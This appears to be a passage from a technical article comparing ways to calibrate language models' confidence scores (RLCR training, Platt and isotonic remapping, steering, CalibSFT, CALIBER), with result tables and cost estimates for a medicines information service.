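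| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | Brier | ECE | Other data: AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Same model, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Same model, probe of activations | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Same model, text classifier | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
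| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model got 63.0% of HotpotQA questions right, so its ECE of 0.37 is the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR's accuracy was 62.1%, so adding the calibration term lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

On HotpotQA, RLCR's lead over the classifier is small. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have a Brier score of about 0.23, compared with 0.22 for the classifier and 0.21 for RLCR. Answer-token probability gave the best ranking of answers. Its ECE was poor, but a Platt map can fix that, so a deployer with log-probabilities and a few hundred labels might have matched RLCR here.

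The results on other datasets are better evidence for training. Both methods had a poor ECE (0.24 and 0.21), and the classifier's Brier score of 0.27 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. But RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68 against the classifier's 0.58, and remapping can't close that gap. The classifier got no labelled examples from the new datasets, a disadvantage that a real deployer could avoid.

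The ranking was different when both methods trained on mathematics. On mathematical problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.15, while RLCR had 0.67 and 0.17. RLCR caught up only after a supervised warm-up on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model. The warm-up reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-only model. Much of the drop came from the model writing stray numbers in place of the answer, and adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

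RLCR's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from access to the model's internals, since the probe, which read the final layer's activations, did worse than the text classifier. The reward mattered more than the written analysis. RLCR still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA without the analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so prompting a model to reflect on its doubts probably won't help a deployer much.

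The medicines service could in principle train the same kind of classifier, because the classifier needs only text. But the service would get at most a summary of a flagship model's reasoning, and it has only a few hundred graded replies, whereas RLCR used 20,000 training questions. Damani and colleagues found that including the RLCR model's analysis of its uncertainty in the text improved classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion.

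### Which gains survive remapping?

If confidence training only corrects the scale of a model's scores, a map applied to the scores can make the same correction with far fewer labels. To test whether training does more than that, one has to remap the scores of both the confidence-trained model and the ordinary one, then check whether any difference remains.

Yaldiz and colleagues did this with their own method, which trains token probabilities. It pushes the probability of the chosen option towards 1 when the answer is right, and spreads the probabilities more evenly across the options when the answer is wrong. They trained three Qwen3 models to judge whether messages were safe, using OpenAI's moderation dataset, and fitted the maps on part of the same data. The table shows the three models' average ECE on that dataset and on XSTest, a different set of safety questions.

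| Map | Moderation: correctness only | Moderation: calibration-aware | XSTest: correctness only | XSTest: calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 7.6% | 15.3% | 10.3% |
| Platt | 8.2% | 6.8% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Isotonic | 4.6% | 3.3% | 8.5% | 4.9% |

Before remapping, calibration-aware training led by 3.7 points on the moderation data. Isotonic regression reduced this lead to 1.3 points. On XSTest, where the map was no longer local, the lead fell only from 5.1 to 3.6 points. The calibration-aware version had the lower ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons across individual models and maps.

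Isotonic regression on the ordinary model gave a lower ECE than calibration-aware training alone in five of six comparisons. A deployer who can have only one of the two should usually prefer isotonic regression. The comparisons used only ECE, so they don't show whether the training improved the ranking of answers.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, by Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), uses a measure that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions. They tested three methods on seven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The first, steering, adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They computed this vector from the average difference between the model's activations on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of the same sentences. The other two methods were ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 questions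 and a variant called DART, which discourages changes unrelated to the directions that represent ambiguity in the activations.

They then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to every version of each model. When confidence came from token probabilities, the gains from fine-tuning and DART often remained, but the gain from steering remained for only one of the seven models, Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that steering mostly shifted the scores, as these four methods do, while fine-tuning also changed which answers got high scores.

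Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers as well as its calibration. On AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have several readings, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's word overlap with the reference answers from 0.554 to 0.628 and cut calibration error from 0.543 to 0.127. DART reduced the error further, to 0.090, but its decision score was almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning's (0.778 against 0.777).

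### Where confidence training fails

Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model already produces. Wang and colleagues sampled stated confidence from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of replies gave a value below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They show that training moves the model towards a confidence value in proportion to

(probability of stating that value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

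Suppose an answer has a 0.6 probability of being right, and in 100 samples the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99 and 0.6 in one. Stating 0.6 gets about 0.12 more reward than average, but training multiplies that advantage by how often the model states 0.6, so the push towards it is only about 0.0012. If the model stated 0.6 in 30 of the 100 samples, the advantage would shrink to about 0.086, but the push would be about 0.026, roughly twenty times stronger.

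Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-8B after RLCR training. Between an easier and a harder set of math problems, accuracy fell by 39.1% while average confidence fell by only 9.7%. In their final results, RLCR has an average AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the original model, so their claim that the training failed to improve discrimination is too strong.

CalibSFT adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right replies get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Training uses equal numbers of replies for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. Adding this step before RLCR cut its ECE from 14.5% to 8.6%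 on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects.

A confidence score can also have a low ECE but be useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Finlay and colleagues tested a method that elicits confidence before the model starts reasoning. On mathematics, their 30-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.508, which is what a nearly constant score would produce.

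CALIBER, their own method, trains the model to state its confidence twice, before and after answering. The first estimate can depend only on the question, so it is trained to match the share of attempts that succeed. The second is trained to match whether the answer given is right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second estimate had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.419 for the original model. A map could have produced that improvement, because AUROC stayed at about 0.58. The larger model's AUROC on GPQA did rise, from 0.63 to 0.73.

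Training can also reduce accuracy on subjects outside the training data. The 30-billion-parameter model answered 54% of GPQA questions correctly before this stage of training, 60% after correctness-only training, and 43% after RLCR. The other confidence methods in the study stayed between 56% and 61%, so the loss isn't inevitable. A provider that checked only the mathematical problems used in training would have missed the drop, because the model's accuracy on those was normal after RLCR.

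### What only the deployer knows

The two models in Finlay and colleagues' study answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. With RLCR, the ECE was 0.55 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one, and the best ECE from any method was 0.30. A constant confidence of 0.05 would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Isotonic regression with labels from SimpleQA had brought five other models to an ECE of 0.06 or less. Training cannot give a model an estimate of its accuracy on questions that its provider never sampled, but a deployer can get one from a modest number of graded replies.

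The deployer also decides which answers count as correct. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match and kept only math problems with numerical answers, because grading errors can destabilize training. A model trained on exact-match grades learns to predict whether its wording will match the reference answer. The pharmacist accepts paraphrases and rejects a correct warning if it comes with a dangerous instruction, and the provider has no record of those judgments.

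Costs of errors are less of a problem for training, since a perfectly calibrated probability serves every deployer. But real training leaves errors, and a provider has to choose where on the scale to tolerate them. In the rewards that Tan and colleagues analyse, the provider can give each risk threshold t a weight w(t). A confidence of q then earns

right: ∫₀^q w(t) dt  wrong: −∫₀^q w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

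A provider with many customers would spread the weight over many thresholds. The medicines service needs accuracy mainly around 5/6 and can use its labels to check that region. Training for a single threshold would serve other customers badly. When Damani and colleagues gave a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is above 50%, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

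Training can make a correct reply more likely, whereas a map leaves a wrong reply unchanged and a classifier only identifies it. Most of that benefit comes from the reward for correctness, which alone raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. The benefit specific to confidence training is an informative score from a single call. RLCR's responses on HotpotQA were longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. At the earlier price of $40 per million output tokens, 157 extra tokens on 10,000 replies would cost about $63 a month, while nine further samples per question would cost $2,520.

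### Do flagship models have calibrated confidence?

The largest model that these studies trained with a calibration reward has 30 billion parameters, so the studies don't show what the method would do for a flagship model. Providers' public reports don't show this either, since the nine that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contained no calibration results.

The medicines service can test a model's stated confidence on its own graded replies, but only roughly. If 60 of 300 replies are wrong and the AUROC is 0.68, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.75. That is precise enough to show that stated confidence helps separate right replies from wrong ones, but not to choose between two models whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths.

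### Fine-tuning through an API

When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, a deployer with a fine-tuning API may need only supervised fine-tuning on right answers to recalibrate it. Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, without any reasoning. ECE fell from 17–30% to 6–9%. On OpenBookQA, which they had not trained on, it fell from 7–19% to 4–5%. This works because supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic penalty as pre-training, which is lowest when probabilities match the frequencies of right answers.

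The medicines service could obtain nearly 500 labels, but the model would have to answer without reasoning. In these tests, that made accuracy about 3 points lower than with reinforcement learning. The API would also have to return log-probabilities for the fine-tuned model. The published figures are also slightly optimistic, because Yaldiz and colleagues used test-set results to choose the best version of each model.

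To improve stated confidence, a deployer could try the supervised stage that Wang and colleagues designed. Without subsequent reinforcement learning, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics from 34% to 14% and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80. On other subjects, ECE fell from 47% to 25%, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. A deployer should therefore fine-tune on questions like those its model will answer, and expect confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones less well on other subjects.

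The method also needs 50 graded replies per question, or 15,000 for 300 questions, so a program would have to do the grading. The model should learn only the confidence from wrong replies, not the faulty text. That requires an API that lets the deployer choose which parts of an example count in training.

OpenAI's cut-off for new self-serve fine-tuning jobs is January 6, 2027, so services that use its models have little time left to start one. If a service tuned GPT-4.1 this month, it would have little time to recover the cost of the labels before the base model shuts down in January. A map also needs refitting for the next model, but that usually takes fewer labels.
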